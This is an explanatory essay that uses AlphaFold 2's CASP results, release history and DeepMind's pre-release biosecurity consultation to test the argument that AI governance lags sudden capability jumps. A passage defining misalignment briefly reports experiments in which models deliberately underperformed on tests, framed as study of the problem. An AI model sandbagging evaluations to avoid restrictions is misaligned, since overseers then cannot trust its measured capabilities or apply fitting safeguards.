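# AlphaFold as evidence on whether governance lags sudden jumps in AI capability

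## AlphaFold 2 and the argument it is used to test

AlphaFold 2 is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built it. In 2020, in a blind test called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements, years before many specialists had expected any method to reach that level. DeepMind released the system's code in 2021 and published its predictions in a free public database.

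AlphaFold 2 also bears on whether sudden progress in AI moves faster than the measures meant to keep it safe. It arrived quickly, anyone could download it, and no independent body had to approve it first. No harm from it is publicly known. People can draw quite different lessons from these facts, and which one is right depends on the relevant biology, the timing of events and exactly how the argument is stated.

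### Proteins and why their shapes were hard to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists find the shape using X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or electron microscopy at very low temperatures. One structure can take years of trial and error on equipment worth millions of dollars, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its result.

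A protein's sequence is far easier to determine than its structure because it can be read from DNA, so known sequences came to far outnumber known structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the number of unique proteins with a known structure at around 100,000, against billions of known sequences. Human proteins had received more attention than most, yet *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of their residues (the amino acids in their chains).

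In principle a computer could fill the gap. The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that the sequence alone should determine the structure. But a chain can bend at so many points that the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein, and trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold spontaneously, some within milliseconds. Levinthal concluded that they pass through a series of intermediate states rather than searching at random, as *DeepMind and CASP14*, a newsletter article from the International Union of Crystallography, recounts.

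Researchers tried two shortcuts. One was to simulate the physical forces that fold the chain, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. The other was to infer the structure from evolutionary evidence. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to come with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related species are probably close together in space.

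AlphaFold 2 builds on the evolutionary approach. It aligns a protein's sequence with the sequences of related proteins. A neural network then keeps two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of every pair of residues, and repeatedly uses each to correct the other. Part of this process enforces the rule that the distances among any three residues must form a triangle. A second stage of the network places each residue in space and adjusts its position and orientation, and the result then goes back through the network for refinement. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures from a public archive. It outputs atomic coordinates and an estimate, for each residue, of how reliable they are.

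### The CASP test and its scores

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994, and it still runs every two years. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a 30 November article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the seventeenth round had just taken place in Rome.

The CASP organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They send out only the sequences, so nobody can tune a method to the known structures. Competing groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, and the organisers publish everything. The 2020 round (CASP14) received more than 67,000 predictions from 97 groups in 19 countries, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment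 of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors superimpose the predicted backbone on the real one and work out what percentage of residues lie within 1 ångström of their true positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

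GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 40% of its residues within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 70. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on structure prediction, gave a rough guide to the scale in a blog post of December 2020, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*:

| GDT_TS | What it usually means |
|---|---|
| About 20 | No better than a random guess |
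| About 50 | The chain takes broadly the right path through space |
| About 70 | The overall fold is accurate, but details are wrong |
| Above 90 | The details are right too, usually including the side groups that hang off the backbone |

These are rules of thumb. Grishin (2020), an assessor for the round, showed another group's prediction for one small protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. It had the right fold but scored only 43, while AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the same protein. Even a perfect prediction would rarely score 100, because experimental structures contain errors and packing molecules into a crystal can bend them slightly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues treated about 90 as the practical ceiling, above which a prediction rivals an experiment.

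The CASP14 results came out on 30 November 2020. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. The organisers called this a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins". That qualification still matters because many proteins work as parts of larger assemblies or switch between several shapes. Moult told Randolph in August 2026, for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that a string of such problems remains open.

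### From the result to a public database

At first outsiders could not use the system, and AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's conference talk had given almost no detail about the method. DeepMind published the full paper in *Nature*, together with the source code, on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the result.

A week later, on 22 July 2021, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public institute for biological data, opened a free database of predictions. According to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021), it held about 350,000 structures and covered nearly every human protein plus those of 20 other organisms, including the fruit fly and the tuberculosis bacterium. On 28 July 2022, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2022), announced in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* that the database was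 growing from nearly 1 million structures to more than 200 million, almost every protein then catalogued. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind sought advice before the release from more than 30 outside experts, some of them in biosecurity.

Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, but EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* remains open. As of September 2026 it offered more than 260 million predictions, free for academic and commercial use.

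### Dual use, misuse and misalignment

Three terms from the debate about AI risk are easy to run together.

*Dual use* describes knowledge or tools that can be used for both good and harm. In September 2026, for example, the AlphaFold database added a section on viruses that infect people, intended to support work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. In principle, someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous could study the same structures. The label "dual use" does not show whether the structures would help such a person in practice.

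*Misuse* is harm that people do with a system that works as designed. For example, a fraudster misuses a language model by having it write convincing letters to victims. Misuse is already common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud with AI as strong and reports that the number of incidents is rising fast.

*Misalignment* is a fault in the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, defines it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The report describes experiments in which models performed below their real ability on tests. A model that did this to avoid restrictions would be misaligned, even if all its users meant well.

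A developer can limit misuse by controlling who can use the system and what they can ask for. These controls do little about misalignment, which calls for changes in how the developer trains and monitors the system.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that sudden progress outruns safety comes down to four claims:

1. AI capability sometimes jumps.
2. Safety measures take longer to build than a jump takes to arrive.
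3. A capability that arrives before its safeguards is likely to do serious harm.
4. This holds for the general systems people worry about.

If all four are true, waiting for a dangerous capability to appear before preparing for it is a bad policy. Defences would have to exist beforehand, or developers would have to withhold the capability until defences existed.

In premise 1, a jump is an advance much larger than the earlier trend or the forecasts of informed people suggested. The premise requires only that jumps happen sometimes. Bengio and colleagues lend it some support when they write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge as they train a new model.

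Premise 2 is about *governance lag*, the time between a capability arriving and measures suited to its risks taking effect. The same experts are more definite about this premise. They say the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Rules can also go out of date. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold misses. Companies can test a model or restrict access to it much faster than a parliament can legislate, and 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of new capabilities in 2025. The premise is therefore better supported for legislation than for safety measures in general, although Bengio and colleagues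 also found little evidence on how well the voluntary measures work over the long term.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is easy to overlook. Late safeguards do not cause harm by themselves. Serious harm from misuse also requires that someone wants to cause it, that the new capability supplies something they lacked, and that no other obstacle stops them. A would-be maker of biological weapons, for instance, also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Premise 3 therefore depends on what specialists call *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what existing technology already allows. Bengio and colleagues write only that waiting for strong evidence "could leave society vulnerable", which is a much weaker claim than the "likely" in premise 3. They add that acting too early can produce ineffective or even harmful policies.

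Premise 4 extends the argument to general systems, which are AI models that can do many kinds of task, often by acting through other software. Narrow AI, the usual contrast, does one task or a few very similar ones. AlphaFold 2 appears to be narrow, since it predicts protein shapes from sequences, but Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor that also handles DNA, RNA and potential drugs, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. AlphaFold 3 is still much less general than a model that writes software, searches the web and carries out instructions.

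### Three readings of AlphaFold 2

On one reading, the case confirms premise 2. A capability that specialists had expected to be years away arrived in 2020, and by the summer of 2021 anyone could download the system. Between those dates, no one carried out a binding or independent review of how it might be misused. On this view, it was luck that the system predicted protein shapes and not something worse, and institutions would have been just as unprepared for a dangerous system.

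Others would count the same history as evidence against premise 3. The tool spread to hundreds of thousands of researchers without the safeguards the argument calls for, and nobody has reported the predicted harm. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in September 2022 that DeepMind knew of no misuse. If a powerful capability can spread this widely without visible damage, then a gap in governance may often do little harm.

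One could also argue that AlphaFold 2 has no bearing on premise 4. A past case is a useful *reference case*, a basis for estimating what will happen in a new one, only if the two share the features that matter. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes and cannot send an email or break into a computer, so on this view its record, good or bad, is not evidence about systems that can.

AlphaFold 2 could both support premise 2 and count against premise 3, since safeguards can be late without anyone coming to harm. Both inferences depend on how dangerous the system was. Governance lag means a delay in measures suited to a capability's risks. If AlphaFold 2's risks were slight, DeepMind's consultation may have been all the review it needed, in which case there was no lag and the example would not support premise 2. Its harmless record would also be a weak test of premise 3, because a tool that could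 do little harm would have done little with or without safeguards.

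## Whether AlphaFold 2 was a sudden jump

Premise 1 is that AI capability sometimes jumps, and people often cite AlphaFold 2 as an example. A jump can be a break from a measured trend or a surprise to informed forecasters, but people also call progress sudden when it is merely fast.

An advance can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. Computer chips got faster for decades at a rate that manufacturers planned around, so their progress was fast but not surprising. A score can also break its trend without surprising specialists, if they already know that a better method is coming. The difference matters for safety because institutions can prepare for fast progress if it is steady. If a trend breaks, extrapolating from it gives the wrong date for the advance, and if specialists are surprised too, asking them would not have helped.

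### The trend in CASP scores

The hardest proteins in CASP are the free-modelling targets, which have no detectable relationship to any protein of known structure. For easier targets, groups can use a related protein of known structure as a template. According to the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, template methods traditionally did better than free modelling, but their accuracy fell sharply when no good template existed. Free-modelling results are therefore a better measure of progress on the underlying problem.

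AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reprints a DeepMind chart of the best team's median free-modelling score in every round from 2006 to 2020. The scores are roughly flat until 2014. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that no model had scored significantly above 40 before 2018, and AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the best score of 2016 at around 40. The 2018 figure of 58 comes from a news story that a forum user reposted (erek, *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins*).

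| CASP round | Best team's median on free-modelling targets |
|---|---|
| 2006, 2008, 2010, 2012, 2014 | Roughly flat, never much above 40 |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 (first AlphaFold) | About 58 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87.0 |

The last step is easy to exaggerate. Dynamically Typed compared a score of nearly 60 in 2018 with 92.4 in 2020, but 92.4 was AlphaFold 2's median over all targets, including easy ones. The like-for-like rise is from 58 to 87, or 29 points. DeepMind's chart also uses only the best of the five predictions a team could submit for each protein, which raises every team's score a little.

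Whether 29 points is a lot depends on how fast scores were rising before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI, measures jumps in years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* asks how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement:

size of jump in years = gain in points ÷ earlier gain in points per year

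AI Impacts gives the example of computer chess, where a jump in 2007 equalled a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. It admits that choosing the earlier rate takes judgement, and whether AlphaFold 2 counts as a sudden jump depends almost entirely on that choice.

In a December 2018 blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the structure-prediction researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi calculated that the first AlphaFold had improved on the previous round by about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold's gain was 18 points, which implies a normal gain of about 10 points a round, or 5 points a year. This conversion is rough, because AlQuraishi used mean scores and the figures above are medians, and it probably makes the earlier rate too high. Counting back from 40 in 2016 at 5 points a year would put the best team of 2012 at 20, no better than a random guess.

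The table below applies three earlier rates to the two gains. The first row uses a hypothetical rise of 5 points in the best median over the ten years to 2016, to illustrate a nearly flat trend.

| Years taken as normal | Earlier gain per year | Size of the 2018 gain (18 points) | Size of the 2020 gain (29 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | 0.5 points | 36 years | 58 years |
| 2012 to 2016 | 5 points | 3.6 years | 5.8 years |
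| 2016 to 2018 | 9 points | – | 3.2 years |

Each gain took two calendar years, so it was ahead of the trend by two years less than the table shows. Measured against the most recent baseline, AlphaFold 2 was only about 1.2 years early. A straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores would have reached 76 in 2020, 11 points below the actual score.

The top row is not much use, because the flatter the earlier trend, the larger any later gain looks. If scores had not risen at all, the result would be infinite. The bottom row understates the jump because it treats the first AlphaFold as part of the normal trend, although that system was also an unusual advance by the same laboratory. One could instead treat the two AlphaFolds as a single event. Together they gained 47 points in four years, which equals a little over nine years of progress at the 2012 to 2016 rate.

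Jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare in the history of technology, according to AI Impacts, which had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though its search was unfinished. AlphaFold 2's jump was smaller than that on either of the recent baselines, and closer in size to the chess jump of 2007. It still has some bearing on what to expect from AI. In discussing AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned several board games, AI Impacts says that a substantial jump in recent AI would raise its expectation of others, provided that people had already been working to improve the measure in question. It had not checked whether anyone had worked on AlphaZero's measure, playing many games with one system. CASP meets the condition, because groups had competed on it since 1994.

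### How the answer changes with the measure

Scores over all targets have a different history. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives a top median of 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which it stagnated. The first AlphaFold raised the winning score by more than 10% in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 92.4.

If the 2018 winner scored about 66, it gained 6 points over the 2016 winner, and AlphaFold 2 gained 26 over that. At the 2016 to 2018 pace, AlphaFold 2's gain would have taken nearly nine years, compared with about three in free modelling. A higher 2018 score would reduce the nine-year figure. The two estimates differ probably because the first AlphaFold made most of its progress on hard proteins. AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that the runner-up, a group led by Yang Zhang, was not far behind once easier targets were included. Progress across the two AlphaFold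 systems therefore looks like a steep trend on hard targets, but like a sudden jump with AlphaFold 2 when all targets are counted.

The older all-target scores also combine progress in using templates with progress in predicting shapes without them. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, the improvements between 1998 and 2002 came mainly on targets of intermediate difficulty, as better search tools found more distant relatives to use as templates. Attempts to build in the physics of folding had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not work for larger ones. The rise to 60 is therefore a poor guide to how fast template-free prediction was improving.

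Progress can also be measured by when predictions crossed a useful threshold. In 2018 the trend line for the best predictions was above 60 even for the most difficult targets. A score above about 50 usually means the backbone has the correct fold, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the 2018 results already solved the problem "as classically defined, for most targets". They described the 2020 results in nearly the same words, evidently by a stricter standard. Most of the breakthrough in getting the fold right had come by 2018.

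In 2020 the predictions did not match experiments for every target. About two thirds of the 96 targets had a prediction scoring above 90. Among the free-modelling targets the share was about 30%, although 75% of them reached at least 80. The organisers could not tell how much of the remaining difference between prediction and experiment came from the predictions, because the hardest proteins also tended to have the least accurate experimental structures, which lowers the score of even a good prediction.

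AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that GDT_TS measures overall shape and penalizes errors in detail only lightly. On GDT_HA, a stricter version of the score, the first AlphaFold was still far from a solution. Someone who followed only GDT_TS would have thought the field was closer to replacing experiments than it was, and would have been less surprised by AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

When AlQuraishi first heard the results, he worried that an unusually easy set of proteins might have produced a false jump. The organisers found that the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds. He also worried that a high median might hide many bad predictions. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, which the system was not designed to handle. The structures of the other two came from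 nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used for proteins with no single well-defined shape.

### What specialists and forecasters expected

AlQuraishi's account is useful because he wrote down some of his expectations in advance. He also competed in the 2018 round, where his system did badly, and he said he went into the meeting feeling melancholy about DeepMind's success.

In his 2018 post, he called the first AlphaFold an "anomalous leap" in a field that had almost completely stagnated for ten years before its recent gains. He wrote that if the new pace continued, the field might get overall shapes right in two more rounds, by 2022, with a mean score of about 85. But he saw no real reason to assume the pace would continue without new ideas. He suspected that some colleagues had left the meeting too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and its engineering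 might not bring the same benefit again.

In December 2020 he described a second expectation, which he had not included in the earlier post. He had thought getting the details right would take another ten years, so most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of around 80. The actual median astonished him, and he wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so fast.

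He was off by only about two years on overall shape. He had suggested a mean of 85 on the hardest targets for 2022, and AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 on them in 2020. On detail, he was off by most of a decade. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. The evidence for this larger error is weaker because he reported that expectation only after the event. But he had little to gain from reporting it, since he was correcting people on Twitter who credited him with predicting the result.

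CASP's programme suggests that he was not alone. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining predictions because they assumed that learning from data would eventually reach a limit and that the final details would require simulating the forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2 got those details right without that step, and no refined model from any group came close to its accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption was probably wrong. AlQuraishi had also considered that this level of accuracy might require physical simulation. The organisers were surprised enough to wonder whether DeepMind had cheated, and one of them tested AlphaFold 2 on a protein his laboratory had been struggling with for ten years.

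From early 2019, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the chances of future events, gave more than an 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031. They clearly did not think the problem was hopeless, but their forecast covered twelve years, and AlphaFold 2 arrived in the second. If the chance had been the same every year, an 80% chance over twelve years would imply about a 24% chance in the first two. Most people would not plan on an event with those odds, but they would not be astonished by it either. The forecast is also loose evidence because AlphaFold 2 did not meet the Metaculus question's strict definition of a breakthrough.

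In both sources, people expected the advance but misjudged its date. That is enough to count as a surprise for premise 1, though a milder one than "nobody saw it coming" suggests.

### How far ahead of the field DeepMind was

If progress had merely been fast, other groups should have been close behind. They did improve, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that automatic servers in 2020 performed about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018. DeepMind did not enter a server, so these results came from other laboratories, which had opened some of the servers to the public. The rest of the field therefore took about two years to catch up with the first AlphaFold and make comparable tools available.

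AlphaFold 2 led the other teams by much more than the first AlphaFold had. In 2018 the first AlphaFold beat the next best team by about 6 points on the hardest proteins, which puts that team at about 52. In 2020 the lead was about 26 points, which puts the runner-up at about 61. The best score among the other teams had therefore risen 9 points in two years, while DeepMind's had risen 29. At 4.5 points a year, the other teams would have needed nearly six more years to reach DeepMind's 87, which they would have done in the second half of 2026. This straight-line estimate of what would have happened without AlphaFold 2 is crude, but it is close to AlQuraishi's date of the late 2020s.

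Top groups had usually finished close together, but AlphaFold 2 led on nearly every protein, and another group scored higher on only four targets. AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold 2 with the next best method and found some proteins on which AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 while the other method's prediction was no better than random.

He objected to a popular comparison with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a neural network beat conventional image-recognition methods by a wide margin and changed the direction of AI research. He thought AlphaFold 2 was a far bigger step, as if the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 had arrived in 2012.

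The methods behind AlphaFold developed much less suddenly. Hou, Wu and colleagues trace deep learning in this field to the 2012 round and the focus on distances between residues to 2014 (*Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, 2019). Their university team used both methods and came third of 98 entrants in 2018. Weeks before the results of that round, the academic Jinbo Xu had published a method that predicted distances in much the same way as the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi thought that, without DeepMind, the field might have combined Xu's distances with the Zhang group's more sophisticated folding software and reached the first AlphaFold's level by 2020. Couteiral, a researcher who joined the field in 2017, similarly writes that the breakthrough owed much to a decade of slow work on a single idea (*Coevolution took us here, but it's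 not enough*).

AlphaFold 2 had forerunners too. DeepMind trained the whole system together, using errors in the final structure to adjust every earlier stage of the calculation. AlQuraishi and another academic group had each published systems trained in this way, but neither could compete with the leading methods. A reader of those papers could have known that such a design was possible, but would have had no reason from their scores to expect that a version of it would soon rival experiments.

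The jump was also confined to one task. CASP separately assesses predictions of how several proteins fit together, and overall progress on that task between 2018 and 2020 was small. The organisers expected the new methods to help with protein complexes in later rounds.

### The argument over takeoff speeds

Ingredients that develop gradually can still produce a sudden result, which is central to the debate about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or all at once. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about this question online that September and used AlphaFold 2 as one of their examples.

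The starting point is a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the economy in steps that people can watch. His test for a slow "takeoff" is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year. He bases this on a general claim about technology, that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will have built a slightly worse one that has already had nearly as much effect.

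Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that earlier versions of a technology nearly always exist, but argued that they need not have a smaller version of the same effect. The first AlphaFold foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, yet only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, where a small change in the design can make an enormous difference to the output. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one further atom to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one.

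The CASP record partly supports him. He mocked the expectation that somebody else would have a system 90% as good before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, and nobody did. The runner-up scored about 70% of what AlphaFold 2 did on the hardest targets, and even that overstates how close it came, because a random guess earns about 20 points. But the reactor is an imperfect comparison, because structure predictions become more useful at several points on the scale. A biologist can learn something from an accurate fold even when the details are too poor to replace an experiment.

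Discussing AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, Christiano said that AI capability jumps when a large laboratory takes over a problem on which the best work had come from individual programmers, because progress is easy where people have spent little. Even then, he thought, the jump amounts to a few years of ordinary progress. He expected the most powerful AI systems to come from an industry that had already invested enormous sums and had no such easy gains left.

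This fits the size of AlphaFold 2's jump, about three to six years on the recent baselines, but it fits the timing less well. If the arrival of a rich newcomer had been the whole explanation, the biggest gain should have come in 2018, when DeepMind first competed. AlQuraishi reasoned the same way and expected the effect to fade. Instead, DeepMind's second gain was larger than its first. Christiano could reply, plausibly, that a large laboratory needs more than one round to apply its advantages, but then his explanation is little help in predicting when a jump will be over.

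Christiano also questioned whether AlphaFold 2 was the right kind of example. His prediction was about value, and he would be surprised only if a research project produced something worth far more than it had cost. He did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that neither version of AlphaFold had yet had much effect on the real world because designing a vaccine already took about a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. But he did not think this supported Christiano's view, since the same obstacles would hold back every early system until one was powerful enough to get around them.

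Their deeper disagreement was about where investment goes. Yudkowsky argued that important inventions often come from a neglected corner of a large field. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no comparable team was trying to build a program like it. Protein structure prediction does not fit this description neatly, because it was a public contest with dozens of groups, several of which were pursuing the same approach as DeepMind. DeepMind still pulled far ahead, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition smooths out progress. But its competitors were mostly academic groups without its resources, so the case is weak evidence about a race among several rich companies.

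This exchange took place ten months after the AlphaFold 2 result, so neither man was predicting it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was claiming credit for past surprises without saying in advance what he expected next. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to some extent to Christiano's own explanation. AlphaFold 2 shows that a system's results can improve abruptly even when its ingredients improve gradually, but one case is not enough to establish how often this happens.

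### How much warning the 2018 result gave

For anyone responsible for safety, the time available to prepare matters more than whether AlphaFold 2 counts as a sudden jump. The first AlphaFold was a public warning in December 2018, almost exactly two years before the AlphaFold 2 result and about two years and seven months before DeepMind released the code.

The warning correctly indicated the direction of progress. It showed that deep learning worked on this problem and that a wealthy laboratory had taken an interest. Anyone could have extended the new trend. A straight line through the 2016 and 2018 results gives a free-modelling median of 76 in 2020 and 94 in 2022. In 2018, that trend would have put predictions good enough to rival experiments about four years away, but they arrived in two.

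An official who consulted a specialist instead of extrapolating from past scores might have prepared even more slowly. AlQuraishi wrote that predicting overall shapes might take four years if the pace held, which he doubted. If asked about detail, he would have said another ten years. By then CASP had 24 years of blind, independently assessed scores, a better record than most areas of AI have, yet a well-informed reader of it could still have been wrong by several years.

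The 2018 result was also a poor guide to who would have the technology. DeepMind had no plans at the time to release the first AlphaFold's source code and seemed unlikely to open a public server soon, so an observer might reasonably have expected its successor to stay inside the company too. But DeepMind explained its method in enough detail for other groups to reproduce the results. By 2020 some public servers were about as good as the first AlphaFold, so keeping the code secret would have delayed other groups by perhaps two years.

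CASP scores also did not show what a malicious person could do with an accurate structure. A prediction scoring 90 is more useful to a biologist than one scoring 60, but whether it would help someone make a dangerous virus is a separate question. Biosecurity specialists could have studied that question without knowing when predictions would become so accurate, and such a study was the most practical use of the warning. Two years is enough time to commission one, consult outside experts and agree on conditions for releasing a better system. It is probably too little time to pass a new law, and in December 2018 few people would have thought there was any hurry.

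## What review AlphaFold received and what was missing

Few people used the two years between the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 to ask how accurate structure prediction might help someone do harm. According to *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, discussions of AI and biosecurity were rare in 2020 and often involved only a handful of people. DeepMind began looking into the question that year. Whether anyone was late in doing more depends partly on how governance lag is defined.

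### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

People who study technology policy described governance lag long before AlphaFold, and they had two different difficulties in mind.

The *pacing problem* is that rules change more slowly than the technology they govern, so a law may fit a version of the technology that nobody uses any more. The obvious remedies are to write rules faster, for example by letting a regulator update technical standards without new legislation, or to slow down releases.

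The British academic David Collingridge described the other difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, its developers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster law-making does not solve *Collingridge's dilemma*, because a quick rule would rest on the same ignorance. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, so that people can correct a mistake once they see it.

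To find a pacing problem in the history of AlphaFold 2, one would compare the date the capability arrived with the date suitable rules did. Collingridge's dilemma concerns knowledge and control, which here means what DeepMind could have learned before the release and what anyone could still change afterwards. By his standard, publishing open-source software is risky because nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied.

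### Four kinds of review

Whether AlphaFold 2 went through a dual-use review also depends on what counts as one. In an *internal* review, the developer's staff assess the system. They know it best, but they work for the organisation that wants to release it. In an *advisory* review, the developer asks outsiders for their opinion, but it chooses whom and what to ask, and it can ignore the answers.

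A review is *independent* if the developer does not choose the reviewers, and the reviewers can examine the system themselves and publish what they find. It is *binding* if somebody can stop the release or set conditions that the developer has to meet. A review can have either property without the other. For example, an outside institute might test a system but have no power over it, or a company might give its own committee a veto.

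| Kind of review | Who does it | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's staff | Yes, by a standing committee |
| Advisory | Outsiders whom the developer chooses | Yes, by more than 30 people |
| Independent | Outsiders whom the developer does not choose | None known |
| Binding | Anyone with the power to refuse | None from outside; the committee's own powers are unclear |

### What DeepMind did before the release

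DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee meets every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members include machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, they regularly suggest that the company change or slow down some of its work, and they point out projects that need outside advice.

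While preparing AlphaFold 2 for the 2020 CASP round, DeepMind realised that the system might solve the problem of predicting protein structures, and that many questions about the consequences lay outside its own expertise. It therefore consulted more than 30 leading figures in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

DeepMind says it began cautiously, considering both accidents and deliberate harm, and how AlphaFold 2 might combine with existing and future technologies. Its conversations with experts persuaded it that the system "would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers remained. It concluded that future advances would need their own careful evaluation. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access.

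The outsiders influenced some of the details. DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions that the system rated as unreliable. The experts convinced it to keep them, clearly labeled, so that biologists would know when to trust a prediction and when to use another method. They also urged DeepMind to give practical help to underfunded fields. It later worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, parasitic infections that mostly affect poor people.

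The committee then endorsed the papers, the open code and the public database. Soon afterwards DeepMind added an online notebook where anyone could enter a sequence and get a structure without installing the code.

Every change that Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe made the release larger or more useful, and none held anything back. One would expect this if the experts looked hard for dangers and found little, or if most of them were biologists who wanted to use the system. An outsider cannot tell which is closer to the truth without knowing who the experts were.

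### What is missing from the record

DeepMind published this account in a company blog post in September 2022, fourteen months after it released the code, and covered deliberate harm in one paragraph. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not name any reviewers or say which practical barriers they had in mind, how many of the experts specialised in biosecurity, or whether any of the experts disagreed. Their conclusion may well be right, but the post does not give readers enough detail to check it.

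A reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret is that a detailed analysis of how a tool could help someone make a weapon might itself help that person. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* leaves information about safeguards out of its published database for a similar reason, and offers it only to people with a legitimate interest. This argument supports withholding the details of a possible attack, but it gives much less reason to withhold the reviewers' names, the number who dissented or the standard they applied. A developer can also show a full analysis in confidence to a government body, which can then tell the public whether it agrees.

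The experts gave advice, but DeepMind made the decision, and nobody outside the company could have blocked the release. Even the committee may not have had that power, since Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write only that it "endorsed" the plan and that its members suggest changes.

No rule required further review of AlphaFold 2. US policy on dual-use research covered only laboratory work with a short list of dangerous pathogens and toxins at institutions that received federal money, so it did not apply to AlphaFold 2, which was privately funded software. DeepMind is based in London, but British law did not require a biosecurity assessment either.

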